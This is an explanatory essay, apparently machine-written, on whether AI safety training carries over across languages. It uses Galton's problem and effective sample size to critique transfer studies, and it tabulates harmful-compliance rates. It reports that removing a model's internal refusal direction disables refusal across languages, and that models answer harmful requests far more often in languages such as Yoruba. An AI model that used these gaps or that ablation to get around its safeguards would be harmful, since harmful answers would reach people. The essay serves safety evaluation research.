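# Non-independence of languages in claims that AI alignment generalizes across languages

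## What does it mean to say that alignment generalizes to an unrelated language?

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection that is usually mostly English. It can then continue almost any passage, including a threat or instructions for a crime. Developers next use alignment training to change how the model behaves. They show it better and worse answers, or score its own answers, until it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. They do most of this training in English too. People then use the model in Hindi, Yoruba and Thai, and it is not obvious that the good behavior it learned in English will carry over to those languages.

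Alignment transfers when a change in behaviour trained in one language, the source language, also appears in another, the target language. This often happens, at least in part. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, took 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and trained several models to prefer the non-toxic one. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of 25 sampled continuations of a test prompt was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average across 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Korean. Preferences can also transfer indirectly, through a reward model (a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would). Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on judgments in one language and used its scores to align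 models in others. In the best cases, human raters preferred the result to an unaligned model more than 70% of the time.

The unrelated-language argument starts from results like these. If training in English changes a model's behaviour in Korean, and Korean is unrelated to English, then perhaps the model has learned something that is not specific to English, such as a general concept of harm or a general disposition to refuse. The argument depends largely on the meaning of "unrelated", for which linguists have several more exact terms.

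### How languages can be alike

A language family is a group of languages that linguists have shown to descend from one ancestor. English, German, Russian, Hindi and Persian belong to the Indo-European family, but Korean does not. Glottolog's *About Languoids*, the guide to a standard catalogue of the world's languages, counted 7,674 spoken languages in March 2026 and sorted them into 246 families and 183 isolates, which are languages with no known relative. When linguists call two languages unrelated, they mean only that nobody has shown that the two share an ancestor.

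Two languages without a common ancestor can still have much in common. Through language contact, communities that meet borrow words and sometimes grammar from each other. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, has many loanwords from Russian, which is Indo-European. A language's script also need not follow its ancestry. Speakers of Tajik and Farsi can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Farsi the Arabic one, so written Tajik looks more like Bashkir than like Farsi. Unrelated languages can also have similar structures. Classifying languages by structure is called typology, which Jäger (2025), in *Computational Typology*, distinguishes from classification by descent. Hindi and Japanese are unrelated, but both put the verb at the end of the sentence and their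 equivalents of "in" and "from" after the noun. English does neither, although it is related to Hindi.

Two languages may be distant in one respect and close in another, and research on language models is sometimes careless about the distinction. *PreAlign* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which studied general language ability and not safety, tested transfer from English to Chinese, Russian, German and Arabic and described the four as spanning "four different language families". They span three, because Russian and German are both Indo-European. English is too, so only Chinese and Arabic are outside the source language's family.

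### The argument and its third premise

With letters standing for whatever languages a study happened to use, the unrelated-language argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers carried out the alignment training in language A.
2. The model's behaviour then changed in languages B, C and D.
3. B, C and D share nothing relevant with A or with each other.
4. So the model learned something independent of language.

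An experimenter can establish the first two premises with good records and good tests. The third is at issue. Without it, the change in B, C and D could have a simpler explanation. The model may have learned something fairly specific to English, which then reached the other languages through shared vocabulary, similar grammar, or training pages that mix languages.

The premise requires the test languages to be unrelated both to the training language and to each other. If a test language is close to the training language, success in it may be a spillover from the training language. The relationship between the test languages matters too. Suppose the training was in Japanese and the tests were in Spanish and Italian. Neither test language is related to Japanese, so the first requirement seems to be met. But *From Text to Thought*, a review of language analysis in psychology, reports that the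 vocabularies of Spanish and Italian overlap by about 80%, and a model that behaves well in one will very likely behave well in the other for the same reason. Success in both languages is therefore little more informative than success in one.

"Relevant" also needs defining, because all human languages share something, if only that people use them to make requests. A shared feature is relevant here if it could let behaviour trained in language A carry over to language B without the model using any language-independent concept. Common ancestry can produce such features, but so can loanwords, a shared alphabet, or translated texts, and those don't show up in a language family tree.

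*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest published form of the argument. Wang and colleagues reason that if the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal encodes a language-independent concept of safety, a pattern extracted from one language should work in others. They tested this by removing the pattern from finished models, without retraining them. Removing the English pattern largely stopped the models from refusing in other languages as well, and patterns taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Because the effect appeared regardless of script, language structure or quantity of available text, they infer that the mechanisms behind refusal "seem fundamentally language-independent".

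A successful prediction favours a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses predicted something else, and that depends on which languages were tested. Wang and colleagues tested fourteen languages from seven families, in seven writing systems. This selection is broad for the field but lopsided, since eight of the languages, including English, are Indo-European and each of the other six families has only one.

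### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor read a paper to the Anthropological Institute in London, published the next year as *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*. Tylor had gathered reports on the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and wanted to know which customs went together, a relationship he called "adhesion". He compared the number of peoples who had both of two customs with the number expected by chance.

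In Tylor's data, a little over thirty peoples named a parent after the child ("father of Mary"), and in 53, by his table, a husband ceremonially avoided his wife's relatives. If the two customs were independent, the expected number of peoples with both would be 350 × (30/350) × (53/350), or between four and five. Tylor put the number expected by chance at four and found fourteen. He also found twenty-two peoples who both named the parent after the child and lived with the wife's family, where chance might have produced eleven. He took these differences as evidence of causes that act on all of mankind.

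The statistician Francis Galton was in the audience, and the journal printed his comments with the paper. He objected that peoples may share a custom because they inherited it from common ancestors or borrowed it from neighbours. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) summarizes his point: the later instances are then copies of an original, and it is a mistake to count each one as a new result of some general cause. Twenty-two coincidences might go back to five or six originals. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll later gave the name Galton's problem to the difficulty of drawing statistical conclusions from cultures or languages that share features through descent or borrowing.

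*Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, a study of whether a language's grammar affects its speakers' saving habits, illustrates how shared ancestry can make unrelated traits look connected. In its example, three ancestral cultures combine two traits in no particular way, and each splits into several descendants that keep all its traits. Anyone who counts only the living cultures will repeatedly see certain traits together, although neither trait ever affected the other.

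Tylor's calculation assumed statistical independence, which Galton doubted. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities, which is why Tylor could multiply them.

Suppose someone whose lights have gone out phones five people to find out whether the whole city has lost power, and all five have no power either. Suppose also that on any evening a building has a one in a hundred chance of an electrical fault of its own. If the five people live in separate districts, local faults would cut power to all of them on only about one evening in ten billion (0.01 to the fifth power), so the city's grid has almost certainly failed. If they all live in one building, a single fault cuts power to all of them on one evening in a hundred, and the last four calls add almost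 no evidence to the first.

The example also clarifies what the third premise requires. The caller needs the five homes' outcomes to be independent only *on the supposition that the grid is working*. They need not be independent in every sense, since a real grid failure would darken all five homes at once wherever they were. Likewise, anyone who believes in a language-independent concept of harm expects success in Korean to go along with success in Arabic, and the argument allows for that correlation. It requires only that, if there were no such concept, success in Korean would not change the probability of success in Arabic. Shared ancestry, borrowing and links in the training text can each make this requirement fail.

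Ignoring non-independence can change conclusions. Bromham and colleagues reanalysed published claims that countries with more infectious disease develop different cultures, for instance more authoritarian ones. Across 50 countries, the associations of disease with authoritarianism, democracy and language diversity became weak or vanished after the team corrected for relatedness and proximity. They point out that an analysis without such a correction assumes that a cultural trait in the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble the same trait in Belgium than in Zimbabwe. In *Solving Galton's problem*, Bromham concludes that observations of languages will usually not be independent, and adds that workable remedies exist.

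Related languages inherit words and grammar from a common ancestor, and a model may use these to treat a German request like an English one. Ancestry can therefore matter for language models, despite the reasonable objection that customs pass from parent societies to daughter societies, while refusing to explain how to build a bomb is a property of the model. Ancestry serves here as a proxy for how similarly the model treats two languages, and it may be a poor one. In Ivanova's tests, one model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik, although Tajik is distantly related to English and Yoruba is not. Researchers therefore need to test whether results cluster by family, by script or by amount of training text. Bromham and colleagues give a similar answer to an objection about fast-changing cultures, which is to test whether the values cluster among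 relatives and correct for it if they do.

### Four claims from the same results

Researchers and readers use the same table of results to support claims of very different strength, and some of these claims depend more than others on the languages being independent.

- The existence claim: transfer happens in at least one language unrelated to the source.
- The average claim: transfer happens on average over the languages people use.
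- The universal claim: transfer happens in any language.
- The mechanism claim: the cause of transfer is something in the model that does not depend on language.

The existence claim needs the least evidence. One clear success establishes it, and with only one target language there are no correlations between targets to account for. If English training makes a model refuse in Thai, that result stands whether or not the model would also have refused in Lao, a close relative of Thai. The remaining statistical questions are whether there were enough prompts and whether the change was too large to be due to chance. Only the first demand of the third premise still applies, because the target has to be unrelated to the source in whatever sense the claim intends. The existence claim is modest, however, since it refutes only the view that alignment never generalizes beyond the training language's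 own family, which hardly anyone holds.

The choice of languages affects the average claim in two ways. First, an average over a convenient set of languages gives the most weight to whichever family supplied most of them. *Average Is Not Enough* (2023), a paper on evaluating multilingual systems, gives an example in which one method beats another on three languages out of four. The three are very similar Iberian languages and the fourth is Indo-Iranian, so the result is closer to a draw. This weighting may be harmless if it matches the population of interest. Nearly half of humanity speaks an Indo-European language, and an average over speakers should reflect that, but an average over the world's 7,674 languages should not. Second, even a well-balanced average has a margin of error, which shrinks as the number of independent observations, or effective sample size, grows. For related languages,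 the effective sample size is smaller than the number of languages tested.

The claim that alignment generalizes to every language resembles what linguists call an absolute universal. Jäger distinguishes absolute universals ("all languages have property X") from statistical universals ("most languages have property X"), and the evidence works differently for the two. One solid failure refutes a claim about every language, even if no independent language shows the same failure, but no finite list of successes proves it. A success supports the claim only to the extent that alignment could have failed in that language, so success in Portuguese adds little after success in Spanish.

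There is already evidence against the claim that refusal itself generalizes to every language. Wang and colleagues found that three models complied with between 57% and 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against less than 10% in English. Their own thesis, as their paper's title makes clear, covers only "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably. In Jäger's scheme that is a conditional universal, of the form "if a language has property X, it also has property Y". Ivanova, who added three languages with little digital text, found universality to be "graded rather than binary". A conditional claim can be true and useful, but it offers little to speakers of languages in which the model doesn't already refuse reliably.

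The mechanism claim is the most ambitious, and researchers often infer it from one of the other claims. Li, Yong and Bach move from an average over 17 languages to an account of neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages. *One Anchor for All* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes the success of English-only safety tuning in new languages to neurons that all the languages share. If the evidence for such a mechanism is that its effects appear in many languages, those languages need to be independent, just as they do for the universal claim. Inspecting the model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence, but that evidence still comes from the particular languages the model was processing, so extending the conclusion to language in general raises Galton's problem again.

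Even if the target languages were independent of one another, testing transfer only from English could not show that a model has a language-independent concept of harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. On the first, the model's handling of refusal is English-centric, meaning that what it learned in English extends to other languages, perhaps because it uses English as a hidden intermediate step. On the second, a pattern learned in any language the model knows well would transfer about equally well. A model that in effect translated every request into English and then applied an English filter would refuse in Thai, Arabic and Korean alike. It would pass every test with English as the source without having a language-independent concept of harm. The tests Wang and colleagues ran with German, Chinese and Thai as sources are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than another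 dozen target languages for English would have been.

A model might also share concepts across languages without behaving the same way in each. *LASA* (2026), which proposes a new method of safety training, argues that models map different languages onto common meanings, but that their ability to tell safe from unsafe requests stays tied to the languages of the safety data. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the English refusal signal inside several models as they read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairs of language and model, less than a tenth of the signal was present. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, with about 27%, which lends some support to an existence claim about internal signals but not to a universal one.

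## What have transfer experiments found, and in which languages?

Researchers noticed alignment transfer before they measured it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings to follow instructions. The paper mentions that the model also followed instructions in languages other than English, although these made up a tiny minority of the training data. The one printed example is a request in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers had picked the prompt by hand and kept no count of successes, and they warned that the model often replied in English to instructions in another language. They concluded only that alignment methods could, in some cases,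 produce the desired behaviour on inputs that no human had supervised. French was also an easy test, since it is Indo-European like English and shares its alphabet and much of its vocabulary.

Two years later, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in each of six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and used each one to align a text-summarizing model in the other five, which gives thirty pairs of source and target language. In one version of the experiment, the summarizing model wrote several candidates and the reward model picked the best. A larger language model compared the chosen summaries with those of the unaligned model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. The average over the thirty pairs was 58.8%. A reward model from another language sometimes did better than one from the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models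 overrate certain words of their own language, and that a model writing in the same language can exploit this more easily. They repeated the experiment with open-ended dialogue, but only in English, Spanish and Russian, which are all Indo-European.

Wu and colleagues also looked for a link between transfer and linguistic similarity, using the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, which records features such as the order of subject and verb. For each of the 123 features available for all six languages, they compared the win rates of language pairs that share the feature with those of pairs that differ. Four features showed a significant difference at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Under a second method, which adjusted the summarizing model itself, English gained most from the Vietnamese reward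 model.

This is only weak evidence for the unrelated-language argument. The rival explanation does predict better transfer between similar languages, but with six languages, only a very large effect could have survived a correction for 123 tests, and the thirty pairs all reuse the same six languages.

### Toxic text after English-only training

English-only training had a larger effect in the experiment by Li and colleagues, who used direct preference optimization. Toxicity fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, the smallest of their six models. It fell from 45.6% to 6.3% in a small version of BLOOM, from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23. Li and colleagues think the larger models kept more of their toxicity because they were trained with a less resource-intensive procedure that changed less than 2% of their parameters.

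Li and colleagues chose the 17 languages because Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, supported them, not to represent the world's language families. They acknowledge that this leaves out low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few tools for training models. Of the 15 languages named in the paper's text, 11 are Indo-European, and the other four are Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian.

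To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked for neurons that several languages share. A neuron here is a small unit of the network that responds to some pattern in the text so far by raising the probability of certain next words. They first trained a simple classifier to detect toxic English comments from mGPT's internal activity. They then selected the 100 neurons, out of 196,608, whose output most resembled what the classifier had learned to detect, and kept the 36 that were active while the model continued toxic English prompts.

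Before the training, these 36 neurons responded to toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages, and after it they were less active in all 17. When the researchers reduced the neurons' activity directly, without any training, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. They argue that English training makes the model's output less toxic in every language because it reduces the activity of neurons that the languages share.

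The direct intervention is good evidence that these neurons contribute to toxic text in many languages, but weaker evidence that they encode a concept independent of language. The search began with English comments and prompts, so it could not have found neurons that matter only in Korean. Some of the words that the neurons promote also share roots across languages. One neuron raises the probability of "propaganda", "corrupt" and "pseudo", along with the beginnings of the Russian words for propaganda and pseudo-, which are international words with common roots. Other neurons promote words that are not related in this way, including one that promotes Chinese, Vietnamese and Italian words for severity and threat.

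Li and colleagues then tried to predict which languages would benefit most. They gave mGPT 200 toxic prompts in English along with translations, and checked how often the model's internal representation of a translation was closest to that of its English original. A high score on this test, called bilingual sentence retrieval, means the model represents the two languages similarly. The scores correlated with the reduction in toxicity at *r* = 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. In three other models, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.78.

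Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish clustered at the top on both measures. All seven are Romance or Germanic languages, the two branches of Indo-European closest to English in vocabulary. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues attribute the top group's results to the alphabet, word order, related words and ancestry it shares with English. The bottom four are less like English, but they also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so this sample cannot separate the two causes. Membership in the Indo-European family does not explain the results on its own, since Hindi and Czech also belong to it.

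The positive correlation does little to decide between the two explanations, because both predict it. The rival explanation is that English training affects a language to the extent that the model processes it like English. The other is that mGPT has a shared concept of harm but processes Korean too poorly to apply it.

### Refusal in fourteen languages

Avoiding a toxic continuation and refusing a harmful request are different behaviours, and one may transfer to a language even if the other does not. Li and colleagues point out that earlier studies of refusal had found limited transfer, even to Chinese, which has a large amount of text.

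Wang and colleagues measured refusal in fourteen languages. They translated 572 harmful English prompts with Google Translate, gave them to three models, translated the answers back into English and used an automatic classifier to identify the answers that complied. The table gives the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answered, for the models as their developers released them.

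| Language | Family | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | Indo-European | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Dutch | Indo-European | 3.0% | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| French | Indo-European | 2.3% | 12.4% | 1.9% |
| Spanish | Indo-European | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Italian | Indo-European | 2.6% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Polish | Indo-European | 9.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
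| Russian | Indo-European | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | Afroasiatic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | Tai-Kadai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | Japonic | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | Koreanic | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The eight Indo-European languages do better as a group. In Gemma, every language outside the family has a higher rate than every language inside it, and in the other two models the groups barely overlap. The amount of available text may explain much of this, since all three models fail in Yoruba, which has the least. But it cannot explain all of it, because Chinese has plenty of text and still does worse than Italian in all three models, including Qwen, which a Chinese company makes.

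Wang and colleagues tested finished models, whose developers may have used safety data in several languages. The table therefore does not show how much of the refusal came from English training. The first premise of the unrelated-language argument, that the training took place in one known language, is unconfirmed for these models.

Wang and colleagues concluded that refusal has a shared, language-independent basis inside a model, but this covers only languages in which the model already refuses reliably. They applied that condition loosely, classing only Yoruba as misaligned although Llama answered a quarter or more of the harmful requests in Japanese and Korean. Ivanova and Oppong and colleagues have since qualified their conclusion about refusal.

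### Twelve languages of one family

A cleaner test of transfer starts with a model that does not refuse and then trains it in known languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. They started from public versions that no longer refused reliably, so any refusals after training had to come mostly from that training. For each language they had 2,889 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. Language models wrote the prompts separately in each language, so unlike Wang and colleagues' prompts, they were not translations of the same English sentences.

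The twelve languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. All of them are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet. Krasnodębska and colleagues call the first six high-resource and the last six low-resource, though Polish and Czech would count as well-resourced in most other studies. The next table gives average harmful-compliance rates on 1,400 new prompts per language.

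| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| English only | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| All twelve, balanced | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| All except English | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |

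English-only training transferred well. Even in the worst case, it cut the average rate of compliance with harmful requests from 68.69% to 9.06%. Krasnodębska and colleagues emphasize the remaining gap, because balanced training left the same model at only 0.77%. Results after English-only training also varied widely by language. The 70B model complied with 2.12% of harmful requests in Polish but 19.80% in Slovenian, another Slavic language. Their conclusion that English-only training is insufficient seems right for the 70B model, but the balanced set contained twelve times as many examples as the English set, so some of its advantage may come from more training rather than more languages. A run with 34,668 English examples, as many as in the balanced set, would have settled this.

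The paper's text reports that balanced training worked best at both model sizes, but its figures contradict this for the 8B model. Across all twelve languages, the 8B model complied with an average of 2.52% of harmful requests after English-only training and 3.52% after balanced training.

Part of the explanation may be that the 8B model often switched to English after English-only training, a habit OpenAI had already seen in InstructGPT. The share of its answers in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal of a Slovak request counts as safe, so it lowers the harmful-compliance rate. But it is weak evidence of a language-independent disposition, because the English-centric hypothesis predicts that a model will fall back on English when it refuses.

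Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time and tested each resulting model in all twelve. They report that transfer works better between related languages, giving Polish and Czech, and Portuguese and Spanish, as examples. The model trained in Spanish complied with 1.93% of harmful requests in Portuguese, and the model trained in Portuguese complied with 2.07% in Spanish. The model trained in Lithuanian complied with more than 14% in both Portuguese and Spanish.

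But closely related languages were not reliably better sources. Training in English or French worked better for Spanish than training in Portuguese did, and better for Portuguese than training in Spanish did. Latvian and Lithuanian are the only two Baltic languages in the sample, yet training in Latvian left an 18.04% rate in Lithuanian, worse than any other source except Portuguese. Training in English also left a lower rate in Latvian (6.16%) than training in Latvian itself did (8.07%). Each source language had only one training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

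For the question of independence, it matters more how two related *target* languages respond to the same training. A few rows show the pattern:

| Training language (8B model) | Tested in Spanish | Tested in Portuguese | Tested in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43% | 0.36% | 2.86% |
| French | 1.14% | 0.79% | 13.36% |
| Czech | 5.14% | 5.36% | 15.50% |
| Slovenian | 8.50% | 7.86% | 7.00% |
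| Latvian | 26.07% | 22.07% | 18.07% |

Some of this pattern is common to all target languages, because training in Latvian worked poorly almost everywhere. But the Spanish and Portuguese figures stay close whether or not the training worked, so the Portuguese result adds little to the Spanish one. Italian is also closely related to Spanish, but its results were quite different after training in French or Czech. Language family is therefore a rough guide to which results will vary together, and it has to be checked against the actual results.

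### Wider samples

Most work from 2026 still covers few languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which looks for neurons that support refusal in several languages, compares English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali because comparable results from earlier methods existed for those four. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to English and nine other languages and found that models refuse more reliably in languages whose safety-related internal connections overlap more with those of English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, finds that safety often degrades in transfer. It reports that several studies attribute this to thin coverage of a language in pretraining, and that structural differences between languages also contribute.

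Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used the widest sample of languages, in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They built a set of harmful and harmless prompts by translating English templates and filling in the blanks, trained several models with examples in 44 languages, and tested them in 60. Sixteen of the test languages never appeared in this training, so they provide a direct test of transfer. The next table gives average harmful-compliance rates, excluding English, for the three models with complete results.

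| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The held-out languages ended at most 1.2 points above the others, so Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that training on the data produces "a transferable refusal behavior" rather than a separate behavior in each language. The averages support this reading, but some held-out languages had very close relatives in the training set. Bosnian was held out while Croatian and Serbian, which its speakers easily understand, were included. Urdu was held out while Hindi, which is nearly the same language in everyday speech but uses another script, was included. Luxembourgish had German and Swiss German, Galician had Portuguese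 and Spanish, and Belarusian had Russian and Ukrainian. Success in these languages is therefore weak evidence of a disposition independent of language.

Only two of the sixteen have no known relative among the training languages: Basque, an isolate, and Georgian, which belongs to the small Kartvelian family of the Caucasus. Both improved a great deal. Llama's rate fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, and Apertus's fell from 13.7% in both languages to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian. Georgian is the stronger test of transfer, because it has its own alphabet, while Basque uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed heavily from Spanish. Apertus refused 5.6% of harmless Georgian requests before the training and 5.3% after, so its improvement in Georgian did not come from refusing everything.

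The results in these two languages strongly support the claim that transfer reaches at least one unrelated language. They don't show how far training in English alone would transfer, because the 44 training languages included fifteen from outside Indo-European and all three models had already been through their developers' safety training.

Language ancestry does not explain the failures either. In Apertus, the highest failure rates among the held-out languages after training were 9.7% in Zulu and 6.9% in Hausa, against an average of about 1.4% in the other fourteen. Zulu and Swahili are both Bantu languages, and Swahili was in the training set, so if ancestry mattered most, Zulu should have had a lower failure rate than Basque. A shortage of text in Zulu and Hausa is the more likely reason, which fits the review's emphasis on coverage.

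Olmo's harmful-compliance rate in Amharic, a language it had trained on, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The initial rate was probably low because Olmo could barely write Amharic and so gave few usable answers of any kind, including harmful ones. English is not always the safest language. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Llama model, complied with 13.0% of the original English requests but only 5.3% of the translated ones, while a larger Olmo model complied with 0% in English and 13.7% in translation.

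Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public Llama model trained on Krasnodębska and colleagues' European data. They used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Seven of the nine, including Thai, Swahili and Javanese, are unrelated to any language in the training data. Outside English, the model complied with 0.0% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary Llama model. This suggests transfer from one language family to several others, but it doesn't show that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The European data always rewards a refusal and MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so a model that learned to refuse every request in every language would get the same score.

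### The samples by family and script

The table sorts the languages of the main experiments by family and writing system. For Li and colleagues, it covers the 15 of 17 languages named in their text; the other two appear only in their charts. The table counts Serbian, which uses two alphabets, as Cyrillic.

| Study | Indo-European, Latin script | Indo-European, other scripts | Other families, Latin script | Other families, other scripts |
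|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (6) | English, German, Spanish | Russian | Turkic: Turkish. Austroasiatic: Vietnamese | None |
| Li and colleagues (15 of 17) | English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Czech | Russian, Hindi | Austronesian: Indonesian | Sino-Tibetan: Chinese. Afroasiatic: Arabic. Koreanic: Korean |
| Wang and colleagues (14) | English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish | Russian | Niger-Congo: Yoruba | Sino-Tibetan: Chinese. Afroasiatic: Arabic. Japonic: Japanese. Koreanic: Korean. Tai-Kadai: Thai |
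| Krasnodębska and colleagues (12) | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian, Latvian | None | None | None |
| Miao and colleagues (10) | English, Afrikaans, Italian | Bengali, Nepali | Niger-Congo: Swahili. Uralic: Hungarian | Sino-Tibetan: Chinese. Koreanic: Korean. Tai-Kadai: Thai |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, trained (44) | English, Albanian, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Norwegian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian, Spanish, Swedish, Swiss German | Bengali, Bulgarian, Greek, Hindi, Macedonian, Persian, Russian, Serbian, Ukrainian | Uralic: Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian. Austronesian: Indonesian, Tagalog. Niger-Congo: Swahili, Yoruba. Turkic: Turkish. Austroasiatic: Vietnamese | Afroasiatic: Amharic, Arabic. Sino-Tibetan: Chinese. Japonic: Japanese. Koreanic: Korean.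 Tai-Kadai: Thai |
| Neuwinger and colleagues, held out (16) | Bosnian, Catalan, Galician, Icelandic, Irish, Luxembourgish, Welsh | Armenian, Belarusian, Nepali, Urdu | Afroasiatic: Hausa, Maltese. Niger-Congo: Zulu. Isolate: Basque | Kartvelian: Georgian |

Indo-European languages make up at least half of every sample, and two thirds of the largest. Wang and colleagues' sample has fourteen languages from seven separate lineages. Neuwinger and colleagues' sample has sixty languages, more than four times as many, but from only thirteen lineages, counting Basque. Many of the added languages, such as Danish, Slovak and Catalan, belong to branches that earlier studies had already covered. None of the samples includes a Dravidian language, such as Tamil or Telugu, or any indigenous language of the Americas, Australia or New Guinea.

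The studies also tend to test the same languages. Chinese and Korean appear in four of the six, often as the only languages from their families. This is mostly because researchers need a translation system, an automatic judge and earlier results to compare with, and these exist for much the same languages. Those languages generally have plenty of digital text, and models handle them best, so average transfer rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample of the world's languages. When several studies report success in Korean, they strengthen the evidence about Korean but don't add evidence from another family.

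Neuwinger and colleagues treated all the translations and variants of an English prompt as a single unit when they calculated margins of error, because these all inherit the prompt's content. They made no similar allowance for dependence among Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian, which they counted as three separate languages in their averages.

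## How many independent tests does a set of related languages provide?

If a model refuses a request in Croatian, its refusals in Serbian and Bosnian add some evidence, but much less than refusals in unrelated languages would. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would carry as much information about a quantity as the correlated measurements do. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) applies the idea to related species.

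Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which two ancestors each have 100 identical descendant species. Measuring all 200 species would provide only two independent observations. Related languages rarely give identical results, so the number of independent tests in a real sample usually falls between the number of families and the number of languages.

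### From correlation to effective sample size

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average harmful-compliance rate across language families and treats the tested languages as a sample. Each language's rate differs from that average, partly for reasons its whole family shares and partly for reasons of its own. Let σ² be the variance of these differences, meaning the average of their squares. Let r be the correlation between the differences of two languages in the same family. It is 0 if knowing one language's difference doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two differences are always equal. Assume for now that languages from different families are independent.

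The average of m independent languages has a variance of σ²/m, so it becomes more accurate as m grows. If the m languages belong to one family, their errors partly repeat each other. The variance of their sum then contains σ² for each of the m languages, plus rσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

Survey statisticians know the second factor as Kish's design effect. They use it when they interview several people in the same household or village, whose answers tend to be alike. To find the effective sample size, set the whole expression equal to σ²/n_eff and solve:

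n_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The result is m when r = 0, and it falls to 1 when r = 1 however large m is, as with the five telephone calls to one building. Two languages that correlate at 0.5 count as 1.33 independent languages. As m grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 a family never counts as more than two.

Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, found a similar limit for species on an evolutionary tree and mentioned human languages as the same kind of data. A tree of 25 plant species had an effective sample size of 5.5 for estimating the flower size of their common ancestor. A tree of 49 mammal species, nearly twice as many, had an effective sample size of only 6.1. In both trees, 15 well-chosen species carried almost as much information as the full set.

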